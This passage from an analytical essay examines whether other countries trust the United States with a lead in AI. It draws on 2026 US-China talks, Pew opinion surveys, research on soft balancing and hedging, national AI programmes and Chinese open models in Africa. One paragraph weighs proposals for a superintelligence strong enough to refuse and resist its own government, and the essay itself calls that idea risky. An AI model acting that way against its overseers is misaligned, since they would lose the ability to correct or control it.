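Chinese President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House gave similar accounts. Neither side had explained which incidents would count or what it would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. An AP report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree* (2026), found no major breakthroughs, though the two governments also agreed to improve crisis communications between their armed forces. The leaders finished their talks without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*.

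*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He and Xi went a little further when they met again in Shenzhen two months later. Bessent had said that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models, and after the meeting he announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He first said this applied to "any military decisions" and then spoke of major operations, which would exclude many decisions. The new promise is broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither included a way to verify compliance.

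A hotline helps both countries avoid an accidental war, but a selfish leader would give up almost nothing by agreeing to one. By Kydd's reasoning, Beijing can therefore learn little about American intentions from it. Washington could make the channel more informative by using it to report an embarrassing accident at an American laboratory before the news leaked. The chip rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said in the same week that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Lead-then-share plans recommend roughly this order, but so far the sharing has been limited to talks.

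### A small lead and a large one

All of this happened while the American lead was small and China could retaliate. China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in motors and magnets, after Trump raised tariffs, and the White House was still trying to restore normal supplies at the September summit. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. By Yoder's reasoning, generous behaviour under these conditions is weak evidence of how a country would use a decisive lead.

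Self-serving behaviour is more informative but still ambiguous, because a government that is afraid of losing its lead may hoard chips that it would share if it felt secure. Fear of China could explain the 2022 export controls and perhaps even the cap on chip sales to Portugal. It does not explain taking a quarter of the revenue from H200 sales or voting against a UN panel that can only write reports, and a larger lead would not obviously change either.

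Four years also covers only two presidents. Biden tried to govern chip exports through published tiers of countries, and Trump through bargaining. Under Trump alone, American policy on chip sales to China reversed twice within eight months of 2025, while a large data centre takes a year or more to build and should run for many years. A country choosing a supplier therefore has good reason to worry that American policy will change while it depends on the chips, even if it trusts the American officials it meets.

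The reversals show what has changed American policy so far. Allies' complaints and company lobbying helped to end the Diffusion Rule, dependence on Chinese minerals made Washington somewhat more cautious, and a judge in California delayed the measures against Anthropic. A decisive lead in AI would make foreign complaints easier to ignore and might provide substitutes for the minerals. American companies and courts could still constrain the government, but they mostly act for Americans. Nvidia, for example, opposed the caps on chip exports to Poland and India because it wanted the sales.

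## Did US conduct after 1991 change how far other countries trust it?

Officials have reasons to hide what they think of the United States, but members of the public in dozens of countries have answered the same survey question about it since 2002. The surveys began too late to show how people reacted to Kosovo, but they cover Iraq, Libya and later events.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks people whether their opinion of the United States is very favourable, somewhat favourable, somewhat unfavourable or very unfavourable. In 2026 it interviewed 42,151 adults in 36 countries, or about 1,170 per country, so a change of two or three points between years may be due to chance. The table adds the two favourable answers together, using figures from Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026).

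| % favourable | 2002 | March 2003 | 2008 | 2009 | 2015 or 2016 | 2017 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 75 | 49 | 53 | 69 | 61 | 50 | 54 | 50 | 41 |
| France | 63 | 31 | 42 | 74 | 64 | 46 | 46 | 36 | 27 |
| Germany | 61 | 25 | 31 | 64 | 56 | 35 | 49 | 33 | 27 |
| Japan | 72 | – | 50 | 60 | 71 | 57 | 70 | 55 | 50 |
| Turkey | 30 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 29 | 18 | 18 | 25 | 13 |
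| Indonesia | – | – | 37 | 63 | 63 | 48 | 57 | 48 | 29 |
| Kenya | 80 | – | – | 91 | 64 | 54 | 78 | 62 | 63 |
| Mexico | 64 | – | 47 | 68 | 66 | 29 | 61 | 29 | 40 |

Favorable opinion of the United States collapsed in France and Germany around the invasion of Iraq, stayed low for the rest of George W. Bush's presidency and recovered within months of Barack Obama taking office in 2009. In Britain it had recovered to 70 percent by May 2003, when the war seemed to have gone well, but fell to 51 percent by 2007 as the occupation went badly. In Turkey, which borders Iraq, it hardly improved under Obama.

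The 2011 intervention in Libya barely changed Western European opinion of the United States, although it changed how Russia and China voted at the United Nations. Between 2010 and 2011, the share of people with a favourable view of the United States rose from 73 to 75 percent in France and fell from 66 to 60 percent in Britain. In Turkey, it fell from 17 to 10 percent. The largest change in 2011 was in Japan, where favourable views rose from 66 to 86 percent, probably because American forces had helped after that year's earthquake and tsunami.

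Opinion fell again when Donald Trump took office in 2017, recovered under Joe Biden and fell once more in 2025. But Trump does not explain every fall. French opinion dropped under Biden, from 65 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2024, which was no better than in Trump's first year.

Opinions of the United States in Pew's latest survey are among the worst on record. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 36 countries, a median of 37 percent viewed the United States favourably and 57 percent unfavourably. Of the 24 countries that Pew had also surveyed in 2025, opinion worsened significantly in 15 and improved only in Mexico. *How South Koreans view their relationship with the U.S.* (DeSilver, 2026) reports the first unfavourable majority in South Korea in over 20 years. Some of the fall may be temporary, because most of the interviews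 took place after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Pew's analysis suggests that opinion worsened in some countries as the war went on.

Distrust of the United States is not consistently greatest where people remember colonial rule. Kenyans were more than three times as likely as Swedes to view the country favourably, as did 56 percent of people in the Philippines, a former American colony. Religion seems to matter more in some places. Only 15 percent of Pakistanis and 19 percent of Malaysians had a favourable view. Among Nigerian Muslims the share fell from 73 to 36 percent in a year, while 82 percent of Nigerian Christians still viewed the United States favourably.

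### Liking, trusting and relying

A country can be popular without being trusted, and people can trust it to keep an alliance without thinking it cares about them. Pew also asked about some of these attitudes separately. The figures below are also from 2026.

| % who | Like the US | Call it a reliable partner | Say it considers the interests of countries like theirs | Have confidence in Trump on world affairs |
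|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 41 | 49 | 26 | 26 |
| France | 27 | 27 | 10 | 15 |
| Germany | 27 | 39 | 23 | 16 |
| Hungary | 58 | 65 | 35 | 44 |
| Sweden | 19 | 31 | 8 | 11 |

The question about other countries' interests comes closest to measuring belief in benevolent hegemony. Across all 36 countries, a median of 32 percent thought the United States took the interests of countries like theirs into account a great deal or a fair amount. The share was much higher in the Philippines (74 percent) and Kenya (68 percent). In Germany it had been 60 percent as recently as 2023, and even between 2002 and 2007 it never fell below 27 percent.

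In all five countries in the table, more people call the United States reliable than think it considers their interests. A country can rely on a selfish ally, as Canada did in Carney's account. But the share of Canadians who call the United States reliable fell from 83 percent in 2022 to 35 percent in 2026, and the share of Germans fell from 83 to 39 percent. The 2022 figures may have been unusually high because Russia had just invaded Ukraine. Even compared with 2021, when 72 percent of Germans called the United States reliable, the German share had fallen by 33 points.

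People can view a country favourably without being willing to rely on it. In spring 2025, when 55 percent of Japanese people had a favourable view of the United States, the newspaper Asahi Shimbun asked respondents whether the US would really protect Japan in an emergency. Only 15 percent said yes and 77 percent did not think so, as Asia Times reported. Yet Japan kept its alliance and the American bases on its soil. Its government may be more confident than its voters, or it may see no better protector, and a survey of the public cannot show which.

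### Whom do people trust with AI?

Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports median results from a 2025 survey that asked people in 25 countries how far they trusted several powers to regulate the use of AI effectively. The survey covered 28,333 adults outside the United States, as well as Americans.

| | Trust | Do not trust |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
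| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

At least six in ten people trusted the United States in India, Israel, Kenya and Nigeria, but most European publics did not. Among Americans, 44 percent trusted their own country and 47 percent did not. China did best in Africa, where more Kenyans, Nigerians and South Africans trusted it than distrusted it. In Japan, only 7 percent trusted it.

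The question was about regulating AI effectively, which is only part of what a lead-then-share strategy requires. The European Union may have scored well because it had passed a broad AI law, and the United States badly because it had not. Someone could also trust Washington to write good rules for chatbots and still fear its AI weapons. Still, many people were probably giving their general opinion of each power. In every country surveyed outside the United States, people who liked America were more likely to trust it on AI. In Turkey, 57 percent of them did, compared with 12 percent of those who disliked it.

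If so, the American advantage over China may have shrunk since. Stanford's 2026 AI Index still used the 2025 figures, according to dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*, but general opinion has moved. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) found that a median of 34 percent had confidence in Xi Jinping to do the right thing in world affairs, compared with 23 percent for Trump. Canadians preferred Xi by 35 to 20 percent, while the Japanese, who live much closer to China, preferred Trump by 25 to 7. Supporters of a democratic lead therefore cannot assume that foreigners accept even the weaker claim that American dominance would be less bad than Chinese dominance.

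### Do governments act on these opinions?

Polls showing a poor opinion of the US abroad would matter little to Washington if foreign governments ignored them. Goldsmith and Horiuchi's *In Search of Soft Power* (2012) tested whether governments ignore such opinion, using the decisions of 58 governments in 2003. "Soft power" is the political scientist Joseph Nye's term for getting what you want by attracting others instead of threatening or paying them.

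They measured opinion with surveys that Gallup International conducted between June 2002 and May 2003, which asked whether American foreign policy had a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect on the respondent's country. Each country's score was the share answering "positive" minus the share answering "negative". They compared these scores with whether each government sent troops to Iraq by the end of 2003, whether it had an agreement in force to shield Americans from the International Criminal Court, and how often it voted with Washington on 14 UN resolutions that the State Department considered important. They expected opinion to matter most for Iraq, which newspapers covered about ten times as much as the court.

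Of the 29 countries with the worst opinion of American policy, 21 percent sent troops, compared with 55 percent of the other 29. Goldsmith and Horiuchi then controlled for eleven other factors, including American aid, trade, NATO membership and whether a country already had troops in Afghanistan. They compared two otherwise average countries, one with fairly hostile opinion and one with fairly friendly opinion.

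| | Hostile public | Friendly public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sending troops to Iraq | 0.2% | 64.1% |
| Chance of a court agreement in force | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Share of important UN votes with the US | 47.5% | 55.8% |

The effect in the first row looks too large to take literally, because the model uses eleven controls for only 58 countries. Without the controls, the estimated rise is still large, from about 20 to 57 percent. Governments can also shape opinion before they announce a decision, but the effect on troops remained when Goldsmith and Horiuchi left out the survey taken after the invasion. An earlier study by Robert Keohane and Peter Katzenstein found no effect, but it used Washington's list of 49 supporters of the war, which included countries that sent no soldiers.

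Turkey is an example of how public opinion could limit support for the United States. Its cabinet agreed to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, and Washington promised $26 billion in return. But 66 percent of Turks thought American policy harmed their country, members of parliament were getting hundreds of text messages a day against the war, and on 1 March 2003 parliament refused. Bulgaria's leaders also wanted to help, and because their public was mostly indifferent, they met little resistance; parliament approved with no votes against. But the Netherlands, Spain and South Korea all sent troops even though their publics were among the more hostile.

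The study covers one year and one very unpopular war, so it is a weak basis for predictions about AI. Still, most AI agreements are more like the court agreements than like Iraq. Few voters follow chip licences or technical standards, so a government could sign up to American ones without much trouble at home. But if Washington asked the same government to help shut down another country's data centres by force, hostile public opinion could matter a great deal.

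### The president or the policy?

Alexander Agadjanian and Yusaku Horiuchi ran an experiment in Japan from 26 April to 2 May 2017 to find out what drives these opinions. They describe it in *Since Trump's election, the U.S. image abroad has plummeted* (Horiuchi and Agadjanian, 2018). More than 3,000 people each read one of eight versions of a statement on American policy, about 40 words long. The versions differed in speaker (Trump or an unnamed congressman), message (cooperative or uncooperative) and subject (security or educational exchange). In one uncooperative version, Trump said that Japan should pay entirely for its own protection. Participants then rated the United States.

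Whether a message was cooperative had about four times as much effect as whether it carried Trump's name. His name made an uncooperative message considerably more damaging but made no significant difference to a cooperative one. The topic of the message hardly mattered. The academic version, Agadjanian and Horiuchi's *Has Trump Damaged the U.S. Image Abroad?* (2020), concludes that Trump had not done irreparable damage to that image.

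That claim goes further than the experiment supports. The experiment measured reactions immediately after people read a few sentences, in one friendly country, three months into Trump's first term. The participants were younger and better educated than most Japanese people. Those who read the congressman's words also knew who was president, which could have made the effect of Trump's name look smaller. The fourfold difference would probably have been smaller if the uncooperative messages had been milder.

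*Trump and US soft power* (2021) analysed Pew's 2017 survey and concluded instead that Trump's personality did most of the damage to US soft power, with his policies adding to it. The survey covers far more countries than the experiment in Japan, but it is worse at separating causes, because people who dislike a president's policies tend to dislike his character too. I would trust the experiment more on whether policy matters, but neither study much on exactly how much each cause contributed.

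By 2026, people separated their opinion of the United States from their opinion of its president much less than before. Schulman (2026), in *International views of the U.S. and its president are increasingly correlated*, compared the two opinions in 23 countries. The median correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.31 in 2017, 0.34 in 2024 and 0.55 in 2026. In 2017, 71 percent of South Koreans who had no confidence in Trump still liked the United States. In 2026, 68 percent of South Koreans who lacked confidence in him disliked the United States.

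One explanation is that foreigners forgave Americans for electing Trump once but not twice. If so, a new president may not repair the damage. But opinions of the country and its president were also closely linked under George W. Bush, and opinions of the country still recovered in 2009.

### What the quick recoveries mean

The 2009 recovery is hard to explain by policy alone. Obama had been president for only a few months, and American troops were still in Iraq. Yet favourable views of the United States had risen by 32 points in France, 33 in Germany and 26 in Indonesia. People seem to have responded to a new leader and to what they expected him to do. Similarly, in 2021 favourable views rose within a year from 31 to 65 percent in France and from 42 to 71 percent in Japan.

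This counts against the claim that Iraq permanently ruined America's reputation, at least among its allies. Some beliefs about the US may recover less well than general goodwill toward it. In 2013, at least three-quarters of people in each of twelve countries, including Brazil, Germany and Japan, thought the US government respected its own people's freedoms. The share fell in some countries the next year, after Edward Snowden revealed how much American intelligence agencies could intercept. By 2026, the median share who thought so across 36 countries was 39 percent, and in 15 of them the share was the lowest on record. People who don't think so doubt the domestic restraint that is supposed to make a democracy's power safe for others.

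Pew's 2026 survey covered neither China nor Russia, so none of this shows what officials there think, but they can see the same swings in American policy. The presidency changed party in four of the six elections from 2004 to 2024. If only one such change in four brought in a president who would abandon an agreement on sharing AI, the agreement would have about a 58 percent chance of surviving three elections, compared with 73 percent in the earlier example of a promise that each election might break.

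If other countries' trust in the US depends on who is president, a president who is popular abroad can rebuild it quickly but cannot pass it on to a successor. Other governments might accept an American lead in AI under a president they trust and still face that lead under a later president they do not trust.

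## How do other states protect themselves against US primacy?

Other governments cannot predict the next American president, but they can prepare for a bad one. The traditional way is to build up arms or form alliances against the strongest state, which realists call balancing. Waltz and Layne expected other great powers to do this after 1991, but hardly any did. In 2004–05 the United States accounted for more than 47 percent of the world's military spending, according to T. V. Paul's *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005). Yet China, France, Germany, India and Russia had not raised their defence budgets much in response or formed an alliance against it.

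Russia later became an exception. Korolev describes Putin's foreign policy as "hard balancing", which means balancing by military means, and China's military growth increasingly looks like hard balancing too. But the rich democracies, which could best afford to arm against the United States, still have not done so.

### Power or threat?

Stephen Walt, a realist at Harvard, argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against whichever state threatens them most, which may not be the strongest one. How threatening a state looks depends on its total power, how close it is, how well its forces can attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. During the Cold War, western Europe and Japan sided with the United States, although it was richer than the Soviet Union, because the Soviet Union was much closer to them and seemed more likely to attack.

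Paul similarly argues that the calm after 1991 held because no major power feared conquest by the United States. Several had nuclear weapons, and Washington had been careful not to intervene in separatist conflicts in China, India or Russia. Vietnam and Afghanistan had also shown that occupying a hostile country for long was close to impossible. He thinks the United States still pursued "quasi-imperial" policies by indirect means, such as installing or propping up friendly governments, but that these policies rarely threatened countries strong enough to balance against it. He therefore does not conclude that American power was benign.

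If Walt is right, good behaviour by Washington can put off balancing by other states. Kagan and Kristol doubted this because they thought foreigners mainly objected to American power itself. Events in January 2026 support Walt's view. American power was much the same as a year earlier, but when Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland, close allies such as Canada began to talk openly about depending less on the United States. In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, Walt (2026) wrote that nobody should be surprised by the world's reaction to Trump's threats.

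A decisive lead in AI would make the United States look more threatening by three of Walt's four measures of threat. It would have more power and better means of attack, and distance would protect other countries less. Only its intentions could still reassure them, and intentions are the hardest of the four to verify.

### Resistance without armies

The invasion of Iraq persuaded some scholars that balancing had already begun in a milder form. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, used the term "soft balancing" for measures that do not directly challenge US military superiority but use institutions, economic policy and diplomacy to "delay, frustrate, and undermine" US policies. Paul expected states to choose soft balancing when the leading state's behaviour worried them but did not yet threaten their independence. They would also want to avoid an open break because they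 could not easily replace the trade and security that the leading state supplied.

Both had the Iraq war in mind. Washington wanted the UN Security Council to approve the invasion. On 10 February 2003 France, Germany and Russia jointly called for stronger inspections instead, and on 5 March their foreign ministers said they would not let a resolution authorising force pass. China took the same position the next day. In NATO, France and Germany held up an American request for the alliance to help defend Turkey, arguing that it would make war look inevitable, though they eventually gave way. President Jacques Chirac of France won support at a summit of 52 African countries, three of which had seats on the Security Council. Turkey's parliament also refused to let American troops invade from its territory.

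These efforts made the war harder to carry out but did not stop it. Paul argues that many potential allies kept their troops at home because the UN had not approved the invasion. He thinks the war's opponents also feared that an easy victory might encourage Washington to attack other countries. Pape warned that soft balancing could lead to hard balancing if the Bush administration continued its aggressive policies, and urged the United States to give up preventive war as a regular policy.

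### Balancing or bargaining?

Lieber and Alexander (2005) disagreed with Pape and Paul. In *Waiting for Balancing*, they found little credible evidence of either hard or soft balancing. In their view, American strategy threatened only a few governments and terrorist groups, while most other countries either shared its aims or had no direct stake. They also complained that soft balancing was hard to define and looked identical to normal diplomatic friction.

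US allies caused plenty of friction before 1991. Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, recall that in the decade after the Cuban missile crisis, France left NATO's military command and bought large amounts of American gold to undermine the Bretton Woods system. The major European allies also refused to help in Vietnam. Nobody thought these countries were becoming America's rivals, because everyone could compare them with the Soviet Union. Similar quarrels looked more ominous in 2003 because that comparison was no longer available.

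Brooks and Wohlforth proposed four other reasons why a state might obstruct the United States. It might want to make money, deal with a danger in its own region, win votes at home or change a policy that it sincerely thought was wrong. They found that every government that opposed the war had at least one of these motives.

Germany's chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, was losing an election campaign in 2002 and needed left-wing voters who opposed war. He promised to stay out of Iraq even if the Security Council approved an invasion. A leader trying to restrain Washington through the Council would hardly have made that promise. In Turkey, more members of parliament voted to admit American troops than voted against, but 19 abstained and the motion fell three votes short of a majority. The main opposition party and the army had expected the unpopular motion to pass and had left the governing party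 to take the blame for it. Russia wanted to protect a $12 billion oil contract and the $8 billion Iraq owed it, and it let France take the lead so that it could keep cooperating with Washington on other matters.

France is the best case for soft balancing, because Chirac often said that he wanted a "multipolar" world. But a leader can say this without acting on it. Brooks and Wohlforth therefore count a policy as soft balancing if it could be expected to limit American power, rather than just express displeasure, and if the government was willing to sacrifice other things it valued to pursue it.

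France's behaviour before January 2003 fails this test. France voted for the resolution that gave Iraq a final chance to disarm, prepared an aircraft carrier and discussed sending up to 15,000 soldiers to join an invasion. If Chirac's main aim had been to limit American power, he would not have offered to help extend it into the Persian Gulf. When he learned that Bush would invade whatever the inspectors found, he tried to avoid a public fight by offering to state France's disapproval and stand aside if Washington did not ask for a second resolution. Bush refused because the British prime minister, Tony Blair, needed that resolution to satisfy British voters and his own party. France began to campaign against the war in earnest only after this refusal.

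That campaign comes closer to passing. It helped deny Washington a majority on the Security Council, and it had consequences: Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, reportedly wanted to "punish France, ignore Germany, and forgive Russia". But Chirac could expect the consequences to be fairly mild because Germany and Turkey were defying Washington too. France and Germany were also trying to repair relations before Bush made any friendly gesture after his re-election in 2004. They would have had little reason to hurry if they had feared American power itself.

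On this evidence, bargaining explains French policy better than balancing does. The test has a weakness, because it depends on separating objections to a particular American policy from objections to American power, which was hard to do in 2003. Only a very powerful state could have invaded Iraq over so many objections, and a French official who feared that success there would lead to more wars was objecting to both the policy and the power.

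Paul, He and Wivel (2025), who defend the idea of soft balancing, concede in *Soft balancing in the regions* that the first writers defined it too loosely. They now reserve the term for deliberate, consistent and sustained efforts to restrain a threatening state and make its actions look illegitimate. Six months of argument over one war barely meets that definition. A better example, which they take from Max Paul Friedman and Tom Long, is the campaign by Latin American governments between 1898 and 1936 for a rule against military intervention. The United States largely stopped sending troops into the region from the 1930s into the 1950s. But the campaign took decades, and the United States still removed Guatemala's president in 1954, using the CIA.

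### Keeping a way out

Most governments do not want to oppose the United States, but they don't want to depend entirely on its goodwill either. Cheng-Chwee Kuik's *The Essence of Hedging* (2008) compares how Malaysia and Singapore handled a similar problem with the rise of China. They would have lost trade by treating China as an enemy, and might have made it one, but trusting it completely would have been reckless. Both countries therefore hedged, combining policies that would help them in opposite circumstances. They traded with China and drew it into regional organisations, which would benefit them if it stayed friendly. They also kept up military ties with other powers, including the United States, in case it did not.

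Malaysia deferred to China more than Singapore did. Kuik explains this partly by what each government needed at home. Malaysia's leaders wanted the economic growth that good relations with China could bring. Singapore, a small state with a mostly ethnic Chinese population and much larger neighbours, was wary of looking like a Chinese outpost. It also built a naval base large enough for American aircraft carriers. If Kuik is right, two countries facing the same great power may hedge differently, and we cannot tell directly from their policies how much they distrust it.

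Hedging is more compatible with friendship than soft balancing is. It also leaves different evidence, because a hedging government pays for an alternative it may never need. In Kuik's cases, the alternative to China was the United States. With AI, many governments depend mainly on American companies, and the alternative is often Chinese.

### National AI programmes

Several governments have spent heavily on AI of their own. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. India's national programme, approved in 2024 with a budget of roughly $1.25 billion, rents out computing power at subsidised prices and supports Indian companies such as Sarvam AI, which is building models for Indian languages. Saudi Arabia set up a state-backed AI company, Humain, in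 May 2025, and the United Arab Emirates released a reasoning model, K2 Think, that September.

K2 Think is a good example of hedging, whether or not its Emirati makers thought of it that way. They built it on Qwen, a model the Chinese company Alibaba had published, and ran it on chips from the American company Cerebras. If Washington stopped selling chips or Alibaba stopped publishing models, the Emirates would still have their copy of Qwen and the machines they had already installed.

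Other programmes give less protection than one might expect from their budgets. European and Indian data centres mostly use American chips, so the US government could still stop new deliveries. But a country that runs a downloaded model in its own data centre could keep its hospitals and tax offices running for some years after a dispute began, unlike one that rents an American model over the internet. A government worried about sudden pressure may find those years worth paying for, even if its model is never among the best.

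A leading state can also make hedging harder by demanding loyalty. In December 2023 Peng Xiao, the chief executive of the Emirati AI company G42, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 a few months later. The UAE kept using Chinese software, which is much harder for Washington to keep out than Huawei equipment.

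Some European caution clearly comes from distrust. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said that it had never stopped serving the court as a whole, but the court still decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product. It had been happy enough with the American software until it changed its view of what the US government might make a supplier do.

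European governments may fear American abandonment rather than domination, though. Brooks and Wohlforth found that when the European Union began building a joint military force around 2000, Europeans mainly feared that the United States would stop helping with crises like those in the Balkans, although some scholars called the force soft balancing. A European data centre can likewise protect against either American domination or abandonment, the two fears that Ikenberry thought a leading state had to calm.

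### Why does a Ugandan model use Chinese AI?

Many African developers now use Chinese AI models. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, explains this mostly by cost, access and freedom to adapt the models. Chinese companies more often publish their models' weights, so a developer in Kampala can train a model further and run it locally without paying for each use. It can therefore be misleading to treat every technology choice as a choice of side.

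Sunflower, a model for Ugandan languages, is Munga's best example. Its developer built it on Qwen 3, a Chinese model, but used Gemma, Google's open-weight model, for newer work. Gemma's smaller versions cost about the same to train, needed less computing power to run and could fit on a phone. Developers could also train them on speech, which matters where many people cannot read well. The developer was evidently willing to switch from a Chinese supplier to an American one for practical reasons, as we would expect if cost and language mattered more than distrust of the United States.

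The wider figures also fit this explanation. Developers have published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Qwen models on Hugging Face, compared with 83,000 of Google's models. These counts are worldwide and show little about how many people use each version. But Munga notes that some Silicon Valley companies have also turned to Chinese models, and they are unlikely to be doing so to protect themselves against American hegemony.

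Still, a developer who downloads a model because it is cheap also gets one that nobody can switch off, and so may hedge without meaning to. Munga lists "agency" among the developers' reasons, which could cover both the freedom to add a language and freedom from a foreign company's decisions. If American companies offered cheap and capable models with published weights, African developers would probably use more of them and lose none of that independence.

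Buying a product doesn't commit the buyer to the seller's politics. Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, distinguish being ahead in a technology from leading other countries, which means getting them to accept your rules and standards. Japanese carmakers studied Ford's assembly line and imported American machinery in the mid-twentieth century, but they had no wish to follow Ford, and they later overtook American companies. By this reasoning, the existence of 150,000 versions of Qwen does not mean that their users follow Beijing, and selling Kenya an American data centre would not make it part of a democratic AI alliance.

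Fang and Zhang's other example, Huawei, shows that governments do not always choose the cheaper supplier. Huawei sold good mobile network equipment at low prices, yet many governments followed the United States in banning it. Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by 2027, although ministers expected this to cost up to £2 billion and delay the networks by two to three years. Britain accepted the cost and delay because it distrusted Huawei and was under heavy outside pressure.

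Distrust shows most clearly in what a buyer will pay to avoid relying on a supplier. Suppose a national health service would lose €200 million if its AI supplier cut it off, and a fallback that prevents the loss costs €10 million a year. If the service thinks the chance of a cut-off is 2 percent a year, the fallback saves an expected €4 million a year and isn't worth buying, but at 10 percent it saves an expected €20 million and is. A fairly small loss of trust can therefore change what a government buys even if the price of AI stays the same.

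A start-up in Kampala has a much smaller expected loss and a tighter budget, so it will usually choose a system on price and language. Distrust will probably matter most for armies, tax offices and hospitals in countries that can afford a second system. Buyers' wealth may explain why Europeans talk about "sovereignty" more often than Africans buy systems that offer it.

States can also buy AI from suppliers other than the United States and China. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that India and the Gulf states, like China, are expanding what they offer to poorer countries. A third supplier can help a country bargain over price and get a model in its own language. It helps less in a dispute with Washington if its data centres also run on American chips.

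### Trading chip-making inputs for a say

A few countries can bargain with the United States instead of hedging against it, because it needs what they make. It relies on the Netherlands for chipmaking machines, Taiwan for chips, South Korea for most of the fast memory that AI chips use, and Japan for many of the chemicals. Some AI strategists want these middle powers to use this leverage while the race with China is still undecided. They would keep supplying and supporting the United States, and in return demand access to the best AI models on the same terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refused, they would threaten to work with China.

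Access to American AI might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. AI creates wealth only when combined with factories, skilled workers and customers, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, the companies may capture only a small part of the gains. But equal access would not give middle powers control over how long that access lasted or how the United States used AI against others.

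Some proposals therefore also demand a superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries. This safeguard would be fully binding only if the AI had enough power to resist its own government. Few American voters would accept an AI with that much power, and it could be disastrous if it turned out to have faults that nobody could correct.

The threat to work with China is also weakest when it comes from the suppliers whose defection would hurt the United States most. Taiwan has more leverage over American AI than any other country, but it could hardly side with a government that claims its territory. Japan and South Korea rely on the American troops they host for protection from China and North Korea. The Dutch company ASML gets the light sources for its machines from a subsidiary in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by stopping those shipments. The United States could also divide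 the suppliers by giving one of them generous terms and ignoring the rest.

Smaller threats would be easier to believe. The Dutch government could refuse to tighten its export controls further until Dutch companies and hospitals had guaranteed access to American models. It could do this without changing sides, and Washington wants such controls enough to have pressed for them repeatedly. The suppliers could also ask for a seat on whatever body decides which foreigners receive a dangerous new model. Every named launch partner for Claude Mythos Preview was American, so they could ask specifically for foreign partners to be included.

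### Would hedging survive a very large lead?

A fallback limits what a leading state can demand. Suppose American AI adds 100 to a country's yearly income and the best alternative adds 80. American suppliers can then charge up to 20 more than the alternative costs before the country switches. If American AI later adds 1,000 and the alternative only 100, they can charge up to 900 more. The country is still no worse off than it would be with the alternative alone, so hedging still protects it from being impoverished. But Washington could demand almost anything in return for the rest of the gains, including votes at the UN or military bases as well as money.

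A fallback does much less for a country's security. An older model may not be able to defend a power grid against a far better model, and Washington might not allow a fallback if it was enforcing safety rules on everyone, as Aschenbrenner wants.

Paul and colleagues expect states to turn from soft to hard balancing when a threat endangers their existence, as Western governments did towards Russia after 2022. If so, governments that now hedge might form alliances and arm once they saw a decisive lead coming, but they could still be too late or too weak. *The Status Quo Coalition* (2023), an essay on ancient and modern balancing, describes how Rome defeated two or perhaps three large coalitions that tried to contain it before it dominated the Mediterranean in the second century BC. The Greek states had earlier balanced in turn against Athens, Sparta and Thebes, but failed against Macedon. Rome's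 rivals had more than a century to respond, whereas Aschenbrenner expects the decisive period in AI to last a few years.

Governments that cannot balance against the strongest side may join it, which scholars call bandwagoning. Walt thought bandwagoning was rarer than balancing, but more likely among weak states that had no useful allies. His reasoning supports Amodei's forecast that more and more countries would join a democratic coalition as its lead grew, though many would join because they lacked alternatives rather than because they trusted it.

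For now, many alternatives to American AI depend on China. The Emirates built K2 Think on a Chinese model, and Ugandan developers could turn down American prices because Alibaba had published Qwen. If export controls set Chinese AI back by several years, these users would keep their old copies but might have nothing comparable to replace them with. These controls, meant to secure an American lead over China, would then also weaken the bargaining position of countries that have no dispute with the United States.

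## What do Chinese officials and scholars object to, and how strong is their case?

The Chinese government offers itself as the remedy for other countries' dependence on American AI. Its officials criticised American dominance for decades before applying the criticism to AI, and some Chinese scholars have taken the argument further. Both groups have an obvious interest in making it, because the United States is trying to stay ahead of China. That is a good reason to check their claims about matters such as chip controls and spying, but it doesn't make those claims false.

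### What does "hegemonism" mean?

Chinese officials use *baquan zhuyi*, or "hegemonism", for the behaviour of a strong state that bullies weaker ones and meddles in their affairs, whereas political scientists usually use "hegemony" for a position of power. The foreign ministry's main paper on the subject, *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), puts *baquan* (hegemony) next to *badao* (domineering behaviour) and *baling* (bullying) in its Chinese title, which Kekenet gives alongside the English.

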